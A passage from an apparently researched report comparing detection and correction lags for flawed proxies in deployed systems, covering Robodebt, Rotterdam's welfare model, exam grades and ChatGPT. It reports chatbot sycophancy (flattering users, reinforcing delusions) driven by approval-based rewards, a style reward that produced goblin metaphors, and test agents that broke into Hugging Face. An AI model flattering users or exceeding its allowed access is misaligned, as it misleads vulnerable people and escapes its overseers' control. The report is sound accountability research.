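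| Correction | Announced November 2019; scheme ended in 2020 | 46 to 71 | The government |

The lawyers detected the fault first, and recipients found the false debts independently. At least 35 months passed between the public criticism and the November 2019 announcement, so most of the delay came after the fault was public.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits, and each year the city re-examines some of them to check that their payments are lawful. For several years, a model the city built with the consultancy Accenture helped choose whom to call in. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains that the model used 315 pieces of information to give each person a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials selected the people with the highest scores each year, 1,000 on average. Some only had to send in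 documents, but others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

The model was trained on people the city had already investigated, so it had no labels for anyone else. Each label recorded whether the investigator had found the benefit lawful or found that it didn't match the person's real situation, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients* in the Algorithm Register, an official Dutch database. The label therefore grouped honest mistakes and late paperwork with deliberate fraud.

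The second problem matters because the city had picked many of these people deliberately rather than at random. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women have something wrong with their benefits. The city investigates 100 men after tip-offs and finds problems in 50 cases, then investigates 100 women at random and finds 20. A model trained on these 200 people will rate men as two and a half times as risky as women, although the real rates are equal. If the city then investigates more men and trains the next model on the results, the mistake can persist.

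Rotterdam's real data had come from tip-offs, random samples and campaigns aimed at particular groups. According to internal documents, about 50% of people in the training data had some illegality, compared with only about 21% in a random sample. Braun and colleagues also found that the training data included just 52 people under 27, when a representative set of that size would have included about 880. Yet age was the model's most important variable, and younger people got higher scores.

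Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team's own report on the city's trial of the model, describes investigations of 151 people with high scores. The city stopped or reclaimed benefits in about 40% of these cases, compared with 30% in a control group. The team caught one serious flaw during the project. Much of the first batch of data reflected what the city knew only after an investigation, so a model trained on it would have been predicting with hindsight, much as Epic's first sepsis model relied on antibiotics. The trial measured success by the rate of findings, which is close to the proxy itself, and a high rate can't show whether the model is unfairly singling people out.

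Accounts differ on what auditors of the model found in early 2021. Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops (2021), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, includes the city's claim that its internal auditors thought the developers had considered bias carefully. But Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) states that the internal audit in February and an external one in April both called for more clarity about how the city was preventing bias. The external report, by the city's independent audit office and summarised in Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, found that responsibility for the model was poorly organised and that nobody could trace how staff had settled ethical questions. It also warned that using low literacy as a variable could bias the results, since literacy in Dutch is related to a person's origins.

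The audit office had identified a risk, and journalists later measured the effect. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years asking European governments for models of this kind, and in the autumn of 2022 Rotterdam agreed to hand over its own. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally left it in the code behind some charts. Braun and colleagues made copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic, such as gender, and ran each copy through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch.

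These results show that the model treated people differently, but they don't show that its predictions were wrong. Some groups may have more problems with their benefits than others, and the journalists didn't have the labels they needed to check. One expert they consulted called the predictions "essentially random guessing". The trial suggests they were slightly better than that, and internal documents described the model as 50% more accurate than random selection. But if 21% of people picked at random have something wrong, a 50% improvement raises the figure to about 32%, so roughly two thirds of those called in would have had nothing wrong.

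The city could have run a similar check itself. Its code included a script to test whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age or district, but staff didn't use it. The Algorithm Register still states that the model didn't process age.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. A WIRED article reprinted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes the suspension to the external audit, while the city told Braun and colleagues that its own assessments had found bias it couldn't remove. The city had already changed the model's variables four times. It planned to train a replacement only on people it had picked at random, which would have solved the problem of tip-offs and campaigns, but later dropped the plan because it couldn't rule out discrimination. An independent committee accepted risk profiling under strict conditions and recommended combining it with random checks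 in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023). The committee considered age an acceptable variable but rejected gender, neighbourhood and low literacy.

The start date is also uncertain. The register gives January 2017, when the trial began, while the city's 2023 assessment gives 2018. The later date could mark the start of general use, although Dutch politicians complained in 2021 that the project was still labelled a pilot after four years.

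| Event | Date | Months from start | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | 2018 (trial from January 2017) | 0 | City of Rotterdam |
| First warning | By April 2021 | At most 39 | City and external auditors |
| Confirmation | By mid-2021 according to the city; March 2023 independently | 30 to 43; 51 to 62 | City staff; journalists |
| Public disclosure | April 2021 for the risk; March 2023 for the measured effects | 28 to 39; 51 to 62 | The audit office; journalists |
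| Correction | Suspended in mid-2021; register gives February 2022 | 30 to 49 | City of Rotterdam |

The audit office is the first detector with a firm date, though the repeated changes of variables suggest that city staff had concerns earlier.

### Why the exam grades failed within days

On the morning of 13 August 2020, pupils across England received their results. They could compare their new grades with their mock exams, the grades their teachers had predicted for university applications, and their friends' results. Within hours, a school could see that its whole year had a similar complaint. Pupils and schools couldn't wait for a study because university places depended on the grades.

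Mia could also check her own debt, but she might need payslips from as far back as 2010, and she wouldn't know whether other people's letters were wrong too. These obstacles probably delayed recognition of the flaw, but by less than the scheme's five years suggest, because Robodebt started as a pilot and grew in later budgets. People can prove an error more easily when they can check it themselves, but the operator may still not act on their proof.

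Rotterdam called in a thousand people a year for interviews, and they couldn't find out whether a score was the reason. The officials who interviewed them couldn't either, because the city deliberately kept the selection method from its investigators. This made the interviews fairer, but it also meant that only someone with the scores of many people could notice a pattern.

When people can check their own results, errors also get corrected in only one direction. Pupils whose calculated grades were too low protested, but those whose grades were too high had no reason to. Ofqual then gave everyone the higher of two grades, which dealt with the grades that were too low but kept those that were too high.

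## Chatbots and AI agents: user approval and style rewards as stand-ins for good answers

Users' approval is a risky proxy for the quality of a chatbot's answers, because someone whose chatbot praises a bad idea has no reason to complain, just as a pupil whose calculated grade was too high had none. Companies use it anyway because they can't check by hand whether hundreds of millions of people are getting good advice. They also retrain their chatbots often, and a small change to the rewards can alter everyone's answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published accounts of two such changes, so both are unusually easy to date.

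### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o answered most people's questions in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such a model on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

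OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the April update, and it considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

If a user asks whether she should put her savings into a café that serves soggy cereal, the model can answer candidly or flatter her.

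| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the primary signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Score from user ratings | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if ratings count for 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Total if ratings count for 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The primary signal is the same in both totals, and it favours the candid answer. Training would still push the model towards flattery once ratings made up more than a third of the total. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.)

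Besides adding the ratings, the update changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed to the problem, although each had looked beneficial on its own. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the teams who investigated afterwards blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

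It is also unclear how new the proxy was. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, was surprised that the company seemed to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from three days earlier, describes training on them as something the company already did. The safest start date is therefore the release of the update, when this particular mix of rewards reached the public.

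### Three days in April

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. They found that engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful on some users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI staff also talk to each new model before launch to see how it feels to use, which they call a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off and, according to three employees, created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI agrees that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but maintains that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never made it into the formal results.

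OpenAI chose to trust the good results from its offline evaluations and A/B tests over these impressions. Its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked about a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Saturday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded that the model "glazes too much" ("glaze" is slang for flatter), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI's staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the update had gone wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation.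 On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder reports that free users got it overnight and that Altman promised it to paying users later on Tuesday.

Users in the A/B test may have liked a model that users in general hated because a thumbs-up records only the reaction to a single answer, and compliments become irritating when they are repeated. OpenAI gave roughly this explanation when it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The people who complained on social media may also have been unlike the people who rated answers. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes data that would distinguish between the two explanations.

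OpenAI went back only as far as a late-March version, known internally as GG, even though Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because GG had improved ChatGPT's maths, science and coding. An earlier warning had come in March, a month before HH came out, when Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

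### The longer history of chatbot sycophancy

Researchers had described the underlying problem before ChatGPT existed. Companies commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, engineers train a *preference model* to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested that this could produce flawed answers that appeal to the people judging them. By 2022 researchers had shown in simple tests that models tended to agree with users who stated their opinions.

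Sharma, Tong and colleagues then tested five chatbot models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in more realistic conversations (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). In one test they asked a factual question and replied to the answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another, a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

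They also looked for the cause in 15,000 human comparisons of answers. They labelled each pair with 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers used a preference model to select answers more strongly, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Human approval therefore seems to have been a decent proxy with a modest bias towards agreement, as in the toy example above.

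ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and two of the five models were OpenAI's. Measured from then to October 2023, the lag for sycophancy in general is about a year, compared with three days for the April update. Researchers, most of them at a competitor, detected the general problem. OpenAI later listed sycophancy among the behaviours that ChatGPT should avoid, but it still had no test for it that could block a launch.

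### After the rollback

OpenAI released GPT-5 as its new default model in August 2025. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GPT-4o in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user drawn to conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience. In the consumer version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting flattery, escalation, bad advice and reinforcing delusions. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The human graders agreed with each other only moderately about individual behaviours, but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

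Other evidence suggests the problem persisted. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. This is reassuring only if the earlier level was acceptable. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic analysis in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Gizmodo describes a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weaker evidence of sycophancy because the user may often have been right.

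Even a real drop in measured sycophancy can be misleading. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position endorsed by a user with how often they adopt one endorsed by a source described as reliable. The two rates are correlated across models. A developer could therefore lower the sycophancy score by making a model more stubborn, which would make it harder for users to correct a real mistake.

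### Do users want flattery?

If people reward flattery, every company that trains on approval will have this problem, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. People trusted the sycophantic one more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again, but they became less willing to repair the conflict. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI that says ‘you’re right’ could be dangerous*, the study had 2,405 participants, and the 11 models in it affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

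Conlon and Schwardmann got a different result. They started from an ordinary chatbot, which was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. When they prompted a second version to flatter more, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. These results are compatible if people like validation only up to a point, which the April update may have passed.

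*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the human comparisons and separated appropriate agreement with the user from inappropriate agreement. In the collection Sharma and colleagues used, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In two other collections, the gaps were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

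But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap rose above the average to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, an open website where people vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, a collection from recruited annotators in five countries, it was −2.3 points. The Chatbot Arena result matters for ChatGPT because a person pressing thumbs-up there is more like a Chatbot Arena voter than a recruited annotator. However, none of the three collections contains OpenAI's ratings, and most of the researchers work at Meta, which also makes chatbots.

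Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This fits OpenAI's suspicion that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

### Who was in a position to notice

Some users devised their own tests for sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written between July and December 2025. Users proposed deliberately weak business plans to see if ChatGPT would object, asked rival chatbots the same question, or repeated a question with the opposite slant. They were less reliable about dates. One user remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and blamed the versions after May, which is hard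 to reconcile with OpenAI's record. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, valued the affirmation and had no complaint.

The people at greatest risk may have been the least likely to notice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. We can't tell from these cases how often chatbots cause crises. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of economic decision, talking to a mildly sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average, probably because it also gave them useful information. But that average is weak evidence about the few people who are prone to delusions and talk to a chatbot for hours a day. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations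 and child exploitation at the time, so the company wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress.

The later correction also conflicted with the company's commercial goals, much as Facebook's broader fix had. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

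| Event | April 2025 update | Sycophancy in ChatGPT generally | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | 24 April 2025, after a trial on some users | Late 2022 | OpenAI |
| First warning | Before 24 April | 2021, about the training method | Expert testers at OpenAI; Cotra |
| Confirmation | 27 April (3 days) | October 2023 (about a year) | OpenAI; Sharma and colleagues |
| Public disclosure | By 26 April (at most 2 days) | October 2023 (about a year) | Users and Altman; Sharma and colleagues |
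| Correction | Patch on 27 April, rollback on 28 and 29 April (3 to 5 days) | Partial, with GPT-5 in August 2025 (31 to 35 months) | OpenAI |

If the employees' account of the Slack channel is right, the expert testers detected the April fault. If the testers had only a vague sense that something was off, then the users who complained that weekend were the ones who detected it.

### The goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, for which OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful and wise mentor. OpenAI also trained its models to play the part well by rewarding answers in the right style. The goal was a good answer with some wit, but the reward turned out to favour metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

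In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look especially alarming, because the words may still have been rare and a single "goblin" in an answer does no harm.

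A larger rise in goblin mentions followed with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI looked for the source and found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Researchers then compared answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

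The other third of the mentions appeared in replies to users who hadn't chosen Nerdy. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the same model answers everyone, and a habit it learns under one set of instructions can carry over to others. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

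Reusing the model's answers could then make the habit stronger. OpenAI rewards a playful answer that happens to mention a goblin, so the model produces more answers with goblins. Engineers take some of its answers as examples for the next stage of training, and the model learns from those examples that goblins are normal. At that point the habit no longer needs the reward. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

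OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress the mentions.

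| Event | Date | Months from start | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | By November 2025; the reward may be older | 0 | OpenAI |
| First warning | November 2025 | 0 to 1 | A safety researcher at OpenAI |
| Confirmation | About March 2026 for the reward; November 2025 for the rise in goblins | 3 to 5; 0 to 1 | OpenAI's researchers |
| Public disclosure | 29 April 2026 for the cause; users had noticed the goblins earlier | 5 to 6 | OpenAI |
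| Correction | Mid-March 2026, but incomplete in GPT-5.5 | About 4 | OpenAI |

The safety researcher who asked for the count was the one who noticed the problem. Mentions of goblins are very easy to find, since anyone with the data can search for the word. OpenAI counted them within weeks but took until about March to trace them to the reward, because the first count gave it little reason to look for a cause.

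### A breach during a test

A more serious case involved AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that the agents' main motive seemed to be an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents were being tested and were not a released product, so there is no release date from which to measure a detection lag.

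### What made the fast cases fast

The GPT-4o update reached everyone within about a day, so people could easily compare Friday's answers with Wednesday's. ChatGPT also had 500 million users a week, so even if only one in a million had complained in public, there would have been 500 complaints. OpenAI had an earlier version ready, so it could remove the fault before it fully understood the cause.

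The goblin mentions reached just as large an audience, and OpenAI could easily withdraw the Nerdy personality because few responses used it. But the mentions increased gradually over several versions, and no single answer looked broken. The March version of GPT-4o also had the same users as the April one, and OpenAI could have gone back to an earlier version. It was sycophantic enough for Altman to complain about it, yet OpenAI restored it as the default and kept GPT-4o in that role until August. A sudden change therefore seems to have mattered more than the size of the audience, although three episodes at one company are too few to be sure.

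Being able to return to an earlier version also helps mainly the operator. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same OpenAI model twice through the company's developer interface, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Outside researchers who want to compare a chatbot with an earlier version may find that version no longer available under the same name.

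## Comparing the lags and the people who noticed

The table below lists the cases from the last four sections. Numbers without a unit are months from the start of use, and "unknown" means no dated source gives a definite answer.

| Proxy | Start of use | First warning | Confirmation | Public disclosure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions worth five likes (Facebook) | January 2018 | Late 2017, an employee | About 22, Facebook's researchers | About 45, Haugen through journalists | About 32, Facebook |
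| "Meaningful social interactions" (Facebook) | January 2018 | Late 2017, an employee, about reactions only | 5 to 8, Facebook's data scientists | About 44, Haugen through journalists | 26 to 29, Facebook, in part |
| Views (YouTube) | 2005 at the earliest | Unknown | Under 8 years, YouTube | Unknown | 2012, YouTube |
| Watch time (YouTube) | 2012 | Unknown | Unknown | By February 2026, lawyers | Surveys as a supplement, date unknown |
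| Engagement (Twitter) | About 2016 | Unknown | 74 to 89, university researchers | 77 to 89, the same researchers | Unknown |
| Cost of care (care-management software) | Unknown | Unknown | By 2019, academic researchers | 2019, the same researchers | Unknown |
| Agreement with past sepsis labels (Epic) | 2018 | Unknown | At most 44, outside researchers | 24 to 44, the same researchers | 36 to 60, Epic; later at many hospitals |
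| Five-year survival gain, effect on the young (liver transplants) | March 2018 | 27 to 39 before the start, a patient group | About 65 for waiting times, BBC News; about 73 for scores, researchers | About 65, BBC News | None by December 2025 |
| The same score, effect on cancer patients | March 2018 | Unknown | At most 54, the operator's monitoring | At most 60, researchers | About 54, the operator |
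| A school's past grades (Ofqual) | 13 August 2020 | Before results day, critics | 0 to 4 days, pupils and schools | The same day, Ofqual | 4 days, Ofqual and the government |
| Agreement with human markers, nonsense essays (ETS) | 1999 | Unknown | At most 183, Perelman | At most 183, Perelman | Filter in 2018; reward for long words remains |
| The same proxy, differences between groups (ETS) | 1999 | Unknown | At most 167, ETS | At most 167, ETS | Unknown |
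| Averaged income (Robodebt) | 2015 | 1 to 13 before the start, government lawyers | At most 24, recipients | At most 24, recipients and other critics | 46 to 71, the government |
| Past investigations (Rotterdam) | 2018 | At most 39, auditors | 30 to 43, city staff; 51 to 62, journalists | 28 to 39 for the risk, the audit office; 51 to 62 for the effects, journalists | 30 to 49, the city |
| User ratings (GPT-4o update) | 24 April 2025 | Before release, testers | 3 days, OpenAI | At most 2 days, users and Altman | 3 to 5 days, OpenAI |
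| Human approval generally (ChatGPT) | Late 2022 | 2021, Cotra | About 12, researchers mostly at a competitor | About 12, the same researchers | 31 to 35, OpenAI, in part |
| Reward for a nerdy style (ChatGPT) | By November 2025 | 0 to 1, a safety researcher at OpenAI | 3 to 5, OpenAI's researchers | 5 to 6, OpenAI | About 4, OpenAI, in part |

Only nine of the 17 rows have both a lower and an upper limit on the detection lag. Six others have only an upper limit, because someone had found the gap by a certain date, possibly much earlier. For example, ETS's software may have given nonsense high marks for 15 years before anyone noticed, or a teacher may have caught it in the first year and never written it down. For watch time and the cost of care, the dates are too poor to set even an upper limit.

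### How the lags compare

Lags in the four groups overlap so much that a system's field is a poor guide to its lag. Chatbots have the shortest lags, from three days to about a year. Recommender lags run from five months for Facebook's ranking to more than six years for Twitter's. The only healthcare lag with limits at both ends is over five years, but the sepsis model's could be much shorter. Lags for scoring systems range from a few days for the exam grades to possibly 15 years for essay marking.

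These lags also measure different things, since the transplant score was flawed from the first day, while Facebook's ranking seems to have got worse over time. For a trained model, the lag depends on which version you count from. Willison notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had five major updates in its first year. OpenAI confirmed the fault in the April update three days after releasing it. That was nearly a year after GPT-4o first came out, but the update's mix of rewards didn't exist for most of that year.

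It may be more useful to compare how long operators took to act once someone had confirmed the gap.

| Case | Time from confirmation to correction |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 0 to 2 days |
| Exam grades | 0 to 4 days |
| Reward for a nerdy style | Weeks at most |
| Facebook's emoji weights | 10 to 11 months |
| Facebook's ranking as a whole | 18 to 24 months, in part |
| Sycophancy in ChatGPT generally | About 22 months, in part |
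| Transplant score, effect on the young | Over 2 years, with no correction by December 2025 |
| Robodebt | At least 35 months |

In several of the slow cases, detecting the problem took less time than acting on it. Facebook's data scientists noticed within eight months that users were unhappy with the new ranking, but the company then took at least a year and a half to act on the surveys.

### What each group could see and prove

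People working for the operator were the first to confirm the gap in eight of the 16 rows where anyone is on record as confirming it. The eight include Rotterdam, where the city's own account is the only evidence. These people had the best access. ETS had a human score and a machine score for each essay, and OpenAI could search ChatGPT's answers for the word "goblin". But employees who could prove a problem couldn't always fix it. According to The Hill, a 2019 proposal at Facebook would have cut the value of emoji reactions, but the company dropped it at the last moment.

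Employees without data were in a weaker position. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI told the testers of its April update to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. This may be why some could say only that the model seemed slightly "off". An impression like that is easy to overrule when an A/B test looks good.

Outside researchers made five of the other eight confirmations, counting Perelman and the researchers at OpenAI's competitor. None had the operator's data, so each needed another source of evidence. The sepsis researchers used a hospital's records, Milli and colleagues used a browser extension, and Perelman wrote a program that produced nonsense. These methods can show that a gap exists, but they rarely show when it began or whether the operator already knew. Researchers usually publish what they find, so the public learns of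 these gaps soon after someone confirms them.

BBC journalists were the first to confirm one of the gaps, by comparing liver patients' waiting times by age. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports had much better evidence, because it could run the model itself and change one characteristic at a time. But it published these results more than a year after the city had suspended the model.

The people a system judges often have excellent evidence about their own case. Pupils and Robodebt recipients were the first to show that their grades or debts were wrong, but only the pupils got a quick correction. The government changed course on Robodebt only when a court case was nearing its conclusion.

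Business partners fall between insiders and outsiders because they can see how a system treats their own material. Hagey and Horwitz cite estimates that, in the first half of 2018, Facebook's new ranking coincided with falls in traffic of 53% at Topix, a site for local forums, 46% at Breitbart and 12% at ABC News. These falls aren't evidence of a flawed proxy, since Facebook had warned that publishers would lose traffic. Peretti's complaint was better evidence because he compared the BuzzFeed posts that did well with those that did badly. But he sent it to Facebook privately, and it became public three years later. Political parties in Poland and Spain also told Facebook what they had seen, and the company's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Partners who depend on an operator for their audience presumably have good reason to complain privately.

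Rotterdam is the only case where auditors gave the first warning. They could question staff and read internal documents, but they identified a risk of bias without measuring it. Still, the city suspended the model within months, so a well-founded warning may sometimes be enough to get a model suspended.

Haugen is the only leaker in the table, and she accounts for two of its rows. Without the documents she leaked, the public would know very little about what Facebook's researchers had found or when. Others had seen both gaps before she did, and she didn't bring about the corrections in the table, which Facebook made in 2020.

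### Do insiders know first?

Outsiders usually made the problem public. Someone other than the operator published first in 12 of the 16 rows with a known disclosure, counting Haugen, who had left Facebook by then. Insiders knew about the problem first at Facebook, but overall, insiders and outsiders each confirmed eight gaps first.

Only the two Facebook rows and the row on liver patients with cancer clearly fit the whole sequence, in which the operator confirms a gap and someone else then reveals it. If an internal warning counts as the operator knowing about the gap, Robodebt and the GPT-4o update also fit.

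Several kinds of case count against the claim. A patient group objected to the transplant score, and critics objected to the exam model, before either was used. Outside researchers were the first on record to confirm the problems with Twitter's ranking, the sepsis model and the cost-based software. Operators have also published faults in their own systems, as ETS did with the differences between groups of test-takers.

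The public learned about the goblins partly from code that OpenAI had published. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that a document the company posted on GitHub contained its instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which twice told the model not to talk about goblins, gremlins and various other creatures unless this was clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people were commenting on the instruction by 28 April 2026. OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

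Even Facebook is an imperfect example. NewsWhip, an outside company that tracks social media, reported on angry reactions in 2019, about eight months before Facebook's researchers confirmed the problem. Its report also found that the ranking change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher. But Nieman Lab pointed out at the time that such content might have become more popular regardless of the algorithm, and NewsWhip could not rule that out.

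Whether insiders or outsiders confirmed a flaw first depended partly on who had the evidence. Outsiders tended to be first when they had their own, such as payslips, earlier grades or hospital records. When the evidence was in the operator's logs, outsiders could suspect a problem but usually couldn't prove it. Outsiders appear to have been first in eight cases, but the true number may be lower because some operators may have known earlier and kept quiet.

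### Who exposes corporate fraud

Economists have studied a similar question with a much larger sample. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, which appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders had brought between 1996 and 2004. They kept cases against American companies with assets of at least $750 million, then removed suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds. (Such cases nearly always settle, so courts rarely establish whether anyone intended to deceive.)

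For each fraud, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who set its exposure in motion, who was often not the person who became famous for it. They credit the Enron case to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. They then set aside the cases in which the company itself had revealed the fraud, about a third of the total, and compared the remaining 152.

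| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

No group dominates the detection of financial fraud, and several of the most important groups had no formal duty to look for it. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their normal work. Detectors with access to inside information were about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements. The media's share then rose to almost a quarter, perhaps because exposing a big scandal helps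 a journalist's career more.

Money also affects whether employees expose fraud. American law entitles people who expose fraud against the government to between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers, and such fraud is especially common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Those who won a reward collected $46.7 million on average. But among employees who gave their names, 82% said that they had been fired, forced out or given significantly different duties.

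Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client that year, compared with about 15% of those who had missed one or kept quiet about it.

These percentages don't transfer directly to flawed proxies. Dyck and colleagues asked who brought a fraud to light, which corresponds to public disclosure, not confirmation. By their standard, Facebook's data scientists wouldn't count as detectors, because they told only their colleagues. Their sample also began with a nearly complete list of lawsuits, since American law firms sue almost automatically when a large company's share price collapses. There is no similar automatic response when a hospital's software ranks patients badly.

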